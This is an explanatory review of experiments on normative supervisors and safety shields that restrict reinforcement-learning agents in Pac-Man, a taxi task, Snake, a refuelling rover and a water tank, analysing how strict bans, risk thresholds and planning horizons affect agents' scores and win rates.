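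The win rate held up well even though the agent had never trained for the restriction, partly because the ban never puts a food pellet out of reach for long. It also helps that the check removes moves only when a scared ghost is within two cells, and scared ghosts can't kill Pac-Man. When the supervisor forces the agent to turn back or wait, the agent is usually in little danger, so it loses a few points for the delay but rarely loses the game. Bans on entering certain cells or regions of the maze don't have this advantage.

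### Loosening the ban

If the norm causes most of the loss in score, relaxing it should recover points. Neufeld and colleagues tried three looser versions on the hunting policy. The first protects only the blue ghost. The second, called "all-or-nothing", bans eating either ghost until Pac-Man eats one, after which it may eat any ghost for the rest of the game. The third is stricter after a violation, when Pac-Man may eat only ghosts of the same colour as the one it has already eaten.

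The last two versions require a memory, which the basic supervisor lacks. They add facts that persist until the end of the game and record whether Pac-Man has eaten a blue or an orange ghost. These facts activate the defeaters that lift the ban.

| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 1,740 | – |
| Ban on both ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 43 | 43 |
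| Ban on the blue ghost only | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 790 | 0 |
| Any ghost allowed after a violation | 91.4% | 1,231.7 | 97 | 55 |
| Same colour allowed after a violation | 90.6% | 1,215.83 | 68 | 57 |

Letting Pac-Man eat the orange ghost recovered 134 points, about a third of those lost under the full ban. The scoring rules account for this gain almost exactly. The agent ate 0.747 more ghosts per game than under the full ban, which added 149 points, and it won slightly fewer games, which lowered its score by 14.

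The permissions that take effect after a violation recovered very little of the lost score. The more generous one raised the score by 22 points and the other by 6, and either gain could be due to chance. Larger gains were hardly possible, because the permissions apply only after the agent has broken the rule, which happens in roughly one game in eighteen. They had a much larger effect on the number of ghosts eaten. Under the all-or-nothing version, Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts with only 55 violations, so it ate 42 of them with permission. A log that lists only violations would omit those 42, although the original norm was meant to prevent them.

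The number of violations also rose, from 43 under the plain ban to 55 and 57. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the increase to what the agent learned. Under the plain ban, it earned the 200 points for eating a ghost so rarely that they hardly affected its policy. Once a first violation made it possible to eat more ghosts, the agent earned those points more often, and they influenced its policy more. The policy then increasingly led Pac-Man into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable.

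The mechanism is plausible, since a permission available only after a violation effectively rewards the violation, but the evidence for it is weak. Counts of rare events typically vary by about their square root, so 43 violations could easily have been 36 or 50, and the difference of 12 between 43 and 55 is only slightly larger than its typical error of about 10. Both looser versions moved in the same direction, which makes a real effect somewhat more likely.

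The explanation also assumes that the agent was still learning while these norms were in force, because otherwise the extra rewards couldn't have changed its policy. This is hard to reconcile with the description of the supervisor as an addition to an already trained agent. If the agents did learn under the check, they had some opportunity to adapt to it, and the 398 points would understate the loss for an agent that met it for the first time.

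Neufeld and colleagues conclude that, for more complex norms, the learning process should also include normative reasoning, for instance by withholding any reward that results from a violation. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* tests the supervisor during training, on a 5 by 3 version of the maze with one ghost.

### The same ban under a different filter

A result from one program may be due to quirks of that program. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* partly checks for this by replacing the theorem prover with answer set programming. There, the programmer writes rules that describe a problem, and a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy all of them. Norms are written as "weak constraints", which the solver may break for a penalty. The game, the 250 training games and the 1,000 test games stayed the same.

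Under the ban on both ghosts, the new filter's agent won 91.2% of its games, averaged 1,217 points and ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games. The article presents this as an improvement on the original supervisor's 90.7%, 1,209.86 points and 43 ghosts, but all three differences are small enough to be chance. Two filters with different logics produced nearly the same result, so the performance loss from the ban doesn't seem to depend much on the filter's logic.

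With only the blue ghost protected, the new filter's agent won 90.6% of its games and averaged 1,366 points, slightly better than the original supervisor's 89.3% and 1,343.8 points over 1,000 games. The article instead compares the new results with the supervisor's 94% and 1,413.8 points from the 100-game test, and suggests that the agent now prefers losing a game to eating a ghost. The drop this is meant to explain appears only in the comparison with the 100-game test.

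The article also tests a more complex norm base. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. The agent won 89.9% of its games and averaged 1,204 points, 13 fewer than under the plain ban. A slightly lower win rate, within sampling error, accounts for the whole difference. The article attributes the lower average to the duty to stop, because waiting loses points. But each stop loses one point, and the agent ate only 45 ghosts in 1,000 games, so stopping directly lowered the average by less than a tenth of a point.

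The filters did differ in speed. The average running time, presumably per game, was 6.7 seconds with the answer set solver and 10.1 seconds with the original supervisor. Logical inference seems to account for little of that time. On the laptop that Neufeld and colleagues used in 2022, the theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions, and 97 milliseconds at most. Choosing a lesser evil took longer, 45.6 milliseconds on average.

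An average game under the ban lasts fewer than 180 steps, so the inference would take about a fifth of a second in total. The timings come from different machines, but most of the 10 seconds must have gone to other work, such as translating the game state, passing data between programs and running the game itself. Neufeld and colleagues call the overhead substantive though not prohibitive. They published no timings for an agent without the check, so the relative slowdown is unknown.

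### When norms give orders

A newer filter that also uses answer set programming caused a far larger loss on a different task. Neufeld and van Berkel applied it in *Normative Narrator* (2026) to a simulated taxi that has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. In their version of the task, rain can turn into a hurricane. As in Neufeld's alternative procedure, the filter allows only the actions that would break the fewest norms.

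The norms here are mostly obligations. A taxi with a passenger must be at the destination and, while it isn't, must head there. During a hurricane, it must be at a safe place or head towards one, and a permission releases it from the duty to be at the destination. A shelter always counts as safe, and home does if there is no risk of flooding.

The taxi delivered its passenger in 98% of 100 test episodes without the filter and in 55% with it. This drop of 43 percentage points is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is typically about 5 points for this comparison. Neufeld and van Berkel attribute the failures to the taxi sometimes waiting so long at a safe place that the episode ended before it could finish the trip.

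The filter eliminated the taxi's failures to head for safety, which had occurred about 7 times per episode. But violations of the duty to be at the destination rose from 2.66 to 6.24 per episode. Any taxi that obeys these norms has to interrupt its trip in a hurricane, so part of the loss comes from the norms themselves. It is unknown how many of the missed deliveries a taxi trained to expect storms could have made, because here too nobody measured how well the best compliant policy performs.

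The ghost ban removes a few moves for a short time and leaves every pellet within reach, whereas the taxi's norms can send it away from its destination and keep it away until time runs out.

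## Why can a stricter prohibition make the agent lose most of its games?

Neufeld and colleagues also tested prohibitions that keep Pac-Man out of parts of the maze. The plain ban on eating ghosts can't stop two scared ghosts from trapping Pac-Man, because the check looks only one move ahead. Neufeld and colleagues note that Governatori and Rotolo proved in 2008 that an agent can sometimes comply only by changing its plans to prevent a situation from arising. The Pac-Man agent doesn't make plans, so Neufeld's team declared certain places off limits instead.

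Pac-Man can't eat a ghost without first eating a power pellet, so the researchers added two prohibitions to the ghost ban, one at a time. The pellet ban forbids Pac-Man to enter the cells that hold the power pellets, and the region ban forbids it to enter areas of 3 by 4 cells around them. The researchers call the resulting norm bases "cautious" and "over-cautious".

### The same norm with different definitions

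Both bans reuse the "danger" rule from the tests in which only the blue ghost was protected. The norm is the same in all three cases:

$$\Rightarrow_O \neg enter_{pacman,danger}$$

The differences are in the definitions that connect this norm to a move. In the original version, going north is forbidden only if it would take Pac-Man into a dangerous place and a ghost is near that place:

$$inNorthRange_{pacman,danger},\; inRange_{ghost,danger},\; O(\neg enter_{pacman,danger}) \Rightarrow_O \neg North$$

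The pellet ban and the region ban drop the middle condition, so they apply at every step of the game, wherever the ghosts are. They differ from each other only in which cells count as "danger". These were the results over 1,000 games each, all with the hunting policy:

| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Best score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the blue ghost only | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 1,750 | 790 |
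| The same, plus the near-ghost rule | 90.1% | 1,361.06 | 1,751 | 810 |
| Ban on both ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.86 | 1,708 | 43 |
| The same, plus the pellet ban | 13.9% | 28.36 | 1,340 | 0 |
| The same, plus the region ban | 0% | −174.95 | 176 | 0 |

The near-ghost rule caused no measurable loss. The researchers added the pellet ban and the region ban to the norm base that bans eating both ghosts, so that norm base is the baseline for each. Against it, the pellet ban lowered the share of games won by 77 percentage points and the average score by 1,182 points. The region ban eliminated every win and lowered the average score by 1,385 points. Luck in the test games can't explain differences this large.

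Both bans worked as intended, and the agent ate no ghosts. But the pellet ban prevented only 43 ghosts from being eaten, and the agent won 768 fewer games, or about 18 fewer for each ghost. The region ban eliminated the remaining 139 wins and prevented nothing further, because the pellet ban had already made eating a ghost impossible.

### Why one ban rules out winning and the other does not

Pac-Man wins by eating all 97 food pellets. The region ban covers areas that contain some of these pellets, so an agent that obeys it can never win. This was deliberate, as Neufeld's dissertation describes the two norm bases as a way to demonstrate that a system puts compliance ahead of winning.

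Even so, the agent could get quite far. Its best game scored 176 points. If that game ended in a collision, as a lost game does, the score includes a 500-point loss, so the agent must have earned 676 points from food after the deduction for time. Pac-Man can eat at most one pellet per step, so it must have eaten at least 76 of the 97 pellets.

The agent under the pellet ban lost 86% of its games, even though it could still win without eating power pellets. The ban leaves all the food available, since power pellets don't count as food, and eating one earns no points in itself. The agent's best game scored 1,340, which corresponds to a win in 130 steps. That is only 30 points below the upper bound for a player who eats no ghosts, so the ban hardly lowers the score a good, lucky player could achieve.

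Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons: the ban creates new places where ghosts can trap Pac-Man, and the learned policy does not account for the ban.

### New dead ends

A forbidden cell blocks Pac-Man but not the ghosts. If a power pellet lies in a corridor, forbidding its cell turns the cells on either side into dead ends for Pac-Man, which cannot escape if a ghost follows it in.

The 2022 article counts four new traps of this kind, and the dissertation counts eight without explaining the change. Two pellets with two neighbouring cells each would give four.

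The maze already had a dead end, but Pac-Man seldom got trapped there. Neufeld and colleagues point out that it contains no food, so Pac-Man never needs to enter it. The new dead ends are probably different, because if the cells next to a power pellet hold food, Pac-Man has to enter each of them to win and then go back the way it came.

Being trapped is also worse under the pellet ban. With the ghost ban alone, only scared ghosts could leave Pac-Man without a compliant move, and it then broke the norm by eating one, which earned 200 points. Under the pellet ban, ghosts are never scared, so a trapped Pac-Man dies. The ban also removes its best means of escape, which is eating the power pellet to make the ghosts harmless.

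The supervisor doesn't allow that escape even when the alternative is losing the game. No norm requires Pac-Man to survive, so standing still and being eaten counts as compliant. The procedure for choosing a lesser evil doesn't help, because it runs only when every action breaks a norm, and standing still next to a power pellet breaks none. If the norm were impossible to obey, the procedure would run and the agent would have more freedom.

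### Standing still

The other cause can stop the agent even when no ghost is near. Neufeld and colleagues observe that when the supervisor removes the best action, the agent takes the second best, which is sometimes Stop. Pac-Man then stays where it is until the game changes enough for another action to rank higher.

The features behind the Q-values help to explain why Stop can come second. According to Neufeld's dissertation, the hunting policy uses four:

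- the number of moves to the nearest food pellet
- whether the next move eats a food pellet
- the number of dangerous ghosts one step away
- the number of scared ghosts one step away

None of these involves power pellets or norms. The policy treats a forbidden cell as ordinary corridor, and the shortest route to food may go through it.

Suppose Pac-Man is in a north-south corridor with a power pellet one cell to the north. The nearest food is two cells north, and the nearest to the south is six cells away. Food would be one step away if Pac-Man went north, two if it stood still, and three if it went south. The following Q-values are invented. They fall by about 10 points for each extra step to the nearest food and by 200 points if a move leaves a dangerous ghost within one step.

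| Position of the nearest ghost | North | Stop | South | Choice without the ban | Choice with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far away | 290 | 280 | 271 | North | Stop |
| One cell south | 290 | 80 | 71 | North | Stop |
| One cell north, on the power pellet | 90 | 80 | 271 | South | South |

With no ghost nearby, the agent stands still. On the next step, the position and Q-values are the same, so it stands still again. If the agent has stopped learning, only a ghost can change these values, because the food doesn't move.

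What happens next depends on where the ghost comes from. In the dissertation, ghosts walk straight ahead until they reach an intersection, then choose a direction at random. A ghost that enters the corridor from the south will keep coming until it reaches Pac-Man. The agent's best move is to eat the power pellet, but the supervisor has removed that move from its options, and the ghost kills Pac-Man. A ghost from the north drives Pac-Man away instead, which may free it.

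It has to drive Pac-Man far enough, though. One cell further south, the food beyond the power pellet is still the nearest, so an undisturbed agent would turn round and come back. The food to the south is closer only from three cells back. Removing Stop from the list of actions wouldn't solve the problem either, because Pac-Man would then pace between two cells.

The two causes can also combine, as in this example, where the ban creates a dead end next to the power pellet and the policy can make Pac-Man wait there.

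### Why the remaining Q-values mislead

Even an agent with good Q-values may cope badly with losing one action. It can still rank the others, but their Q-values depend on the action it lost.

If Pac-Man stands still with no ghost nearby, it pays one point for time and is back in the same state $s$. With an invented discount factor of 0.97, the value of standing still is then

$$Q(s,Stop) = -1 + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s,a') = -1 + 0.97 \times 290 \approx 280.$$

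The 290 is the value of going north. Stop scores well only because the calculation assumes that Pac-Man will go north on the following step. South gets its 271 points in the same way, from a plan to step back, return and then go north. Stopping ranks higher because it delays the move north by one step rather than two.

Under the pellet ban, Pac-Man can't go north on the next step or on any later one. To describe what its actions are really worth, we need Q-values in which every future choice is also limited to compliant actions. In a position where the outcome is certain, these are

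$$Q_C(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in C(s')} Q_C(s',a').$$

If Pac-Man waits forever and no ghost comes, it loses one point per step, for a discounted total of $-1/(1-0.97)$, or about −33 points. If a ghost comes, Pac-Man can also lose 500 points. The learned Q-value of 280 is therefore more than 300 points too high for an agent that keeps waiting. Going south is also worth less than its learned Q-value of 271, but it is the better choice because it leads to the food six cells away and the rest of the maze.

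Restricting future choices can only lower an accurate Q-value or leave it unchanged. The agent would still choose correctly if all the values fell by the same amount, but some fall much more than others. Actions that got their value from the forbidden route lose the most, and these may be the ones that rank highest once the filter has removed the best action.

Neufeld describes the problem as training an agent in one Markov decision process and running it in another. The second has the same maze and scoring but lacks some of the transitions, and the agent never learned to maximise its reward without them.

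This mismatch also exists under the ghost ban, but it does little harm there. When a scared ghost blocks the way north, it is often sensible to wait a step or two and then go north. The ghost moves on or stops being scared, and the action becomes available again, which roughly matches the assumption behind the Q-value. The near-ghost rule also lifts once the ghost has gone. Under a permanent ban, the agent can end up waiting for the rest of the game.

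### Which cause does more damage?

No experiment separates the two explanations. Neufeld and colleagues don't report how often Pac-Man died in one of the new dead ends or how many steps it spent standing still, and we can't work out either from the scores. An agent that eats 40 pellets in 80 steps before a ghost catches it gets the same score as one that eats 70 pellets and survives for 380 steps, most of them spent waiting.

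The scores suggest that lost games went about equally badly under both bans, even though the region ban put some of the food out of reach. Wins under the pellet ban can't have averaged more than 1,340 points. If they averaged between 1,200 and 1,340, the lost games must have averaged between about −160 and −185. Under the region ban, every game was lost and the average was −175. This similarity would make sense if Pac-Man usually got stuck or trapped at the edge of a forbidden area long before it ran out of food it was allowed to eat. But the evidence is weak, because very different games can produce the same average.

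Putting real walls where the power pellets are would be a fairly simple way to test for the main cause of the losses. The dead ends would remain, but the distance to the nearest food would be measured around the blocked cells, so the policy would no longer try to go through them. If the agent went back to winning about 90% of its games, the main cause would be that the policy doesn't account for the ban. If it kept losing, the main cause would be the dead ends and the lost means of escape.

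The closest existing evidence comes from the small 5 by 3 maze, where an agent that had also trained under the ban on power pellets won 81.2% of its games while obeying it, so such a ban doesn't have to make an agent lose most of its games. But Neufeld didn't test an agent in that maze that was given the ban only after training. The small maze also has only one power pellet, in a corner, where forbidding it probably blocks fewer routes.

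The two causes call for different repairs. Any player that obeys the ban faces the dead ends, although a careful one could wait to enter until the ghosts were far away. The misleading Q-values are a problem only for an agent that learned without the ban. Neufeld and colleagues see the agent's standing still as a good reason to learn the task and the norms together.

### When should an agent give up its task?

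Neufeld and colleagues write that it will sometimes, but not always, be desirable for a supervisor to enforce the norms even when this stops the agent from doing its job. They also say that some applications may need a guarantee that a bad outcome never happens, however rare it would be.

They don't say how to tell these cases apart. A reasonable first step is to ask whether any agent could obey the norm and still do the task. No agent could under the region ban, so someone has to decide whether the norm or the task matters more. If the norm matters more, an agent that never wins is doing what it should. Under the pellet ban, an agent can obey and win, as this one did in 139 games, so most of its losses were avoidable and the fault is in the design.

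Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route includes a private road that it may not use. The car should refuse to complete the trip if its destination is on that road, but take another route if the road is only a shortcut. In the second case, a car that waited at the entrance indefinitely would be useless. In Neufeld's harder version, the street leading to the private road is one-way, so by the time the supervisor steps in, the car can only drive on or reverse, and both are illegal.

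It also matters whether doing nothing is safe. An agent can obey any set of prohibitions by standing still, as long as nothing forces a violation. In another of Neufeld's experiments, an agent that gave the norms strict priority over its score stayed in its starting position. Freezing may be the right response for a factory robot when a person comes too close, but it isn't for a car on a railway crossing or for Pac-Man in a corridor with a ghost approaching.

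The norm base can account for the danger of stopping. The supervisor's logic already allows exceptions, so a defeater could permit Pac-Man to eat a power pellet when a dangerous ghost is about to catch it. Another option is to make survival a duty and rank it above the pellet ban. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* uses this kind of ranking for a classic dilemma in which a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but has to take a child to hospital. Helping the child ranks higher, so the preferred solution is to break the promise. Either change would let Pac-Man escape from a ghost, at the risk of eating one later, but neither would stop it from waiting beside a power pellet when no ghost is near.

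Whoever runs the system also needs to know when the agent has stopped working. Violation reports won't show this, because the agent always has a compliant action under the pellet ban, so it could lose 861 games out of 1,000 without a single report. To detect this, the supervisor would also have to record how often it removes the agent's preferred action and whether the agent is still making progress.

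## How likely must a violation be before an action is forbidden?

The pellet ban and the region ban made the Pac-Man agent's rules stricter by keeping it out of certain places. A designer can also make a check stricter or looser without changing any norm, by setting how much risk of a violation an action may carry. The cautious check in the Pac-Man studies forbids any action that carries a risk of violation.

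To compare this with more lenient rules, let $p_k(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent breaks a norm within the next $k$ steps if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as it can. The horizon $k$ is the number of steps the check covers.

| Rule | Forbids action $a$ in state $s$ if |
|---|---|
| Cautious check | $p_k(s,a) > 0$ |
| Fixed threshold | $p_k(s,a) > \lambda$ |
| Relative threshold | $\delta \cdot p_k(s,a) > \min_{a'} p_k(s,a')$ |

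The Pac-Man check is a cautious check with a horizon of one step. The fixed threshold $\lambda$ and the relative threshold $\delta$ both come from *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022). $\lambda$ is the largest risk the designer will accept, while $\delta$ limits an action's risk relative to that of the safest action available. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest action, and with $\delta = 1$ only the safest action passes.

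A relative threshold always allows the safest action, but the same group's *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) points out that a fixed threshold can forbid every action. The 2022 version therefore adds a fallback to the fixed threshold, allowing only the safest action when every action is too risky. In the trap where the normative supervisor gave East, West and Stop the same score, this fallback would have ruled out East, the only move certain to break the norm.

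### A 5% risk for 50 points

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns 50 points more than its ordinary route but carries a 5% chance of breaking a norm. Whether a rule allows the shortcut can depend on how safe the ordinary route is:

| Rule | Ordinary route has no risk | Ordinary route has a 4% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious check | Shortcut forbidden | Both routes forbidden |
| Fixed threshold, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Shortcut forbidden | Both too risky, so the fallback allows only the ordinary route |
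| Fixed threshold, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Shortcut allowed | Shortcut allowed |
| Relative threshold, $\delta = 0.5$ | Shortcut forbidden | Shortcut allowed |

The last row shows what happens to the relative threshold when the safest action has no risk. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, so the rule forbids every action with any risk, for any $\delta$ above zero, and the relative threshold becomes a cautious check. Könighofer and colleagues also describe their threshold in words as a limit on how much risk an action may add to the lowest possible risk. Under that version, a limit of 10 percentage points would allow the shortcut in both columns.

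A designer could instead allow the shortcut and subtract a penalty of $P$ points for each violation. The shortcut is then worth $50 - 0.05P$ points more than a safe route, so it stops being worthwhile at a penalty of 1,000 points. An agent that knows the odds will accept a risk $p$ for a gain of $g$ points whenever $p < g/P$. With a penalty of 1,000 points, it accepts a risk of up to 1% for 10 points and up to 20% for 200 points. A penalty therefore works like a threshold that rises with the reward, unlike a filter's fixed threshold.

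All of these rules judge one decision at a time, and small risks add up. If the robot takes the shortcut 20 times and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

To keep the total risk over 20 trips at 5%, the robot would have to limit the risk of each trip to about 0.26%. Someone who sets $\lambda$ at 5% because that risk seems acceptable may be thinking of the whole job, but the filter applies $\lambda$ to each decision.

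### How a shield calculates the risk

A probabilistic shield works backwards from the states that count as violations. It gives each of those states a risk of 1. Every other state has a risk of 0 when no steps remain. With $k$ steps remaining, the shield averages over the possible outcomes of each action and then assumes that the agent will choose the safest one:

$$p_k(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{k-1}(s'), \qquad v_k(s) = \min_a p_k(s,a).$$

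Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $v_k(s)$ is the lowest risk the agent can achieve from $s$.

Suppose the robot's shortcut is a narrow corridor, and another robot enters from the far end one time in ten. If that happens, our robot can drive on and certainly collide, or reverse and collide half the time. The risk of taking the shortcut is then

$$0.1 \times \min(1,\, 0.5) + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.05.$$

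The figure of 5% is correct only if the robot reverses when it meets the other one. If it always drives on, its risk is 10%. A fixed threshold of 0.1 would force it to reverse, because both options exceed the threshold and the fallback allows only the safer one. A relative threshold of 0.5 would let it drive on, since driving on is exactly twice as risky as reversing. A shield can therefore allow a move whose risk is calculated as if the robot will be cautious later, without enforcing that caution. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is optimistic and mention a stricter one that uses the highest risk any later behaviour could produce.

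To calculate these risks, the shield needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. If other agents are moving about, it also needs a model of their behavior, which engineers can write from knowledge of the task or learn from observation. The model can leave out the reward, because points don't affect the risk. The normative supervisor needs none of these probabilities, but it can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 90% one.

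The cautious check requires much less knowledge than a threshold, because it depends only on what can happen and not on how often. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield that only has to keep an agent out of bad states remains valid if its model includes every transition that can occur. The model may also include transitions that can't occur, but these may make the shield stricter than necessary. This is a practical argument for caution, since it is often easier to list what another driver might do than to estimate how often they will do it.

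### Looking further ahead

The length of the horizon matters as well as the threshold. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built cautious shields with an unlimited horizon. Their method treats the task as a game against the environment and computes the states from which the agent can always prevent a violation, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent in those states.

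One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow opening the valve at 97 litres, since the level could reach only 99 in that second. The valve would then have to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank could overflow.

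A shield with a longer horizon could also have kept Pac-Man out of corridors with a scared ghost at each end, provided it had a model of how ghosts move.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, in the sense that they forbid an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. This guarantee is limited because a shield still forbids an action that would almost always turn out well, and it forbids more actions when the model is coarse.

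### Shields that cost nothing or helped

The 2017 study compared agents that trained with a shield in place against agents that trained without one, on four kinds of task.

| Task | What the shield prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visiting coloured regions in two grid worlds | Hitting walls or another robot; in the smaller grid, staying on a bomb for more than two steps | The shielded robot tended to learn faster and had no negative rewards |
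| Car learning to drive clockwise around a block | Hitting a wall | The shielded car learned faster and never crashed; the other was still crashing at the end |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Running out of oxygen; surfacing too early with no divers on board | No change in performance |
| Hot-water tank, with a reward based on energy use | Overflowing, running dry or switching the valve too soon | Both versions found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

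Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones in every case. Computing the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less. In the smaller grid world, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, but a shielded robot and an unshielded one with the ordinary penalty both did.

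The results are weak evidence of how much reward an agent might lose under a strict norm, because the rewards already discouraged most of what the shields prevented. The grid worlds subtracted points for a violation, and a car that crashed lost points and went back to the start. In *Seaquest*, a submarine that runs out of oxygen loses a life and with it the chance to score. The tank's reward depended on energy use and apparently not on overflowing, but the shield was still harmless there because the agent could reach the lowest energy use without breaking the rules.

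### Snake with different thresholds

Könighofer and colleagues tested probabilistic shields on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze and wins by being first to eat all the apples of its own colour, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. The agent chooses a direction only at crossings. While its snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each exit from the next crossing, allowing for everything the opponent may do in the meantime.

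They call this online shielding because the shield calculates during the game, and only for the crossings the snake reaches. A shield computed in advance has to cover every possible state, which took about six hours for a horizon of 10 steps in a comparable earlier study they cite.

They timed 200 online calculations for each horizon from 10 to 29 steps:

| Horizon | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | Less than 1 second in every case |
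| 20 steps | Less than 1 second on average, about 3 seconds at worst |
| Close to 30 steps | More than 10 seconds on average, minutes at worst |

The shield's computation time grows exponentially with the horizon, and the shield is not guaranteed to finish before the agent has to decide. The method therefore suits agents that have time between decisions and can safely wait for an answer.

In the first test, the shield looked 15 steps ahead and allowed only the safest exits, the strictest setting of the relative threshold. The shielded agent won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded one 54. This difference is far too large to be chance, but the unshielded agent was a weak baseline because its policy lacked information that the shield provided. Its only feature was the distance to the next apple, so its Q-values could not reflect where the other snake was. It lost 100 points for every lost game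 but could not learn to avoid collisions.

Later tests used neural networks that received the positions of both snakes and the apples. One conservative agent earned points for eating apples and for winning that way, but none for cutting off its opponent. During training, it earned more with any of the shields than with none, but did slightly worse with $\lambda = 0.01$ than with $\lambda = 0.5$. The researchers' explanation is that the stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first. This is the clearest sign in their results that too low a threshold makes the agent lose more games, though the effect was small.

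Another agent was reckless. It earned 100 points for any win, including one by cutting off its opponent, so it had a reason to go near the other snake. After training, the researchers tested each version for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one set at $\lambda = 0.01$:

| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 698 | 906 |
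| Shield, $\lambda = 0.01$, with a penalty for each forbidden action | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, $\lambda = 0.5$, with a penalty for each forbidden action | 741 | 925 |

The top row is the best comparison with Pac-Man, because the agent trained without a filter and received one afterwards. With the filter, it won 43 more games, about three times the typical error for such a difference, and its average reward rose from 78 to 96. Adding a filter to a finished policy therefore doesn't have to lower its score, even when the policy has learned to take risks.

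The other rows show a different kind of loss. An agent that had trained with a shield won about 200 fewer games when the researchers removed the shield. The agent had seldom or never experienced the collisions that the shield prevented, so it hadn't learned to avoid them. Subtracting 100 points for each forbidden action helped only partly. When tested with the shield, the four agents won between 906 and 925 games, a spread that chance could explain.

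Phasing out a shield may work better than removing it suddenly. Carr and colleagues trained agents on six tasks and recorded the average number of violations per task during 5,000 training episodes and again afterwards. Agents without a shield committed 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with a permanent shield committed none. When the shield was switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes, agents committed 502 violations after training. When it was phased out by applying it less and less often, they committed 5.

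### The rover that never arrived

Refuel, one of those six tasks, shows how a shield can stop an agent from doing its job. A rover has to cross a 6-by-6 grid from one corner to the opposite one, avoiding an obstacle on the diagonal. Moving drains its battery, which it can recharge at certain stations. It has only unreliable information about its position and battery level, and its moves don't always have the intended effect.

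The shield sends the rover back to recharge just before it could get too far from a station, so the rover may need several attempts before its moves happen to take it far enough to reach the goal. Carr and colleagues varied the maximum length of an episode and found that the shielded rover never reached the goal in very short ones. The unshielded rover, which risked running out of power, often got there in under 13 steps. The difference faded in longer episodes because the shielded rover had time to try again.

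The shield is designed to keep the rover from getting permanently stuck. It allows only actions after which the rover can still reach the goal without risking a violation. Carr and colleagues prove that an agent will eventually reach the goal if it keeps trying every permitted action, but the proof doesn't limit how many steps this takes. The proof also wouldn't cover the Pac-Man agent waiting next to a power pellet, because that agent chooses Stop every time and never tries the other permitted moves.

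The reward in Refuel helps to explain the difference from Snake. The rover earns 10 points for arriving, and Carr and colleagues list no penalty for a collision or an empty battery, which end the episode. In a short episode, a rover that avoids risk scores nothing, the same as one that takes a risk and fails, so taking the risk doesn't lower its score.

Their Obstacle task is the opposite case. The agent earns 1,000 points for finding the exit of a maze and loses 1,000 for stepping into a trap. Without a shield, an agent choosing moves at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. The shield also made learning much faster.

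### When does a filter cost nothing?

The experiments fit a common pattern:

| Task | What a violation does to the reward | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, ban on eating ghosts | Earns 200 points | The hunting agent loses a quarter of its score |
| Refuel, short episodes | Ends the episode, with no listed penalty | The rover never arrives |
| Obstacle | Loses 1,000 points | The agent learns faster |
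| Snake, reckless agent | Loses 100 points if the collision loses the game | The agent wins 913 games instead of 870 |

When the reward already penalises what the filter forbids, the filter mostly removes mistakes. This fits the cases in the 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues where enforcing safety improved performance. If breaking the norm would increase the agent's reward, the agent loses that extra reward when the filter blocks the violation.

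The penalty is only part of the explanation. Refuel has the same rewards in long episodes, where the shield does little harm, and the water-tank shield was harmless although the reward apparently ignored overflows. More generally, the loss depends on whether an agent that obeys the filter can earn as much as the best unrestricted agent in the time available. If it can, the norm itself causes no loss, and any loss comes from a policy poorly adapted to the filter. A penalty for violations makes it more likely that the two agents can earn the same, because it lowers what the unrestricted agent can gain from breaking the rule.

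A filter cannot raise the score of an agent that already plays as well as possible, because it only removes choices. The gains in Snake and Obstacle therefore depend partly on how poorly the agents played without the filter, and a better-trained agent would probably gain less.

A filter may also make little difference because the danger is unlikely. In Evade, another of the six tasks, an agent has to escape from a faster robot. Most of the actions the shield forbids there would rarely lead to a collision, so the unshielded agent earns about as much reward as the shielded one. Carr and colleagues note that such a shield could in principle lower performance. A threshold would help here because it would allow actions that carry very little risk.

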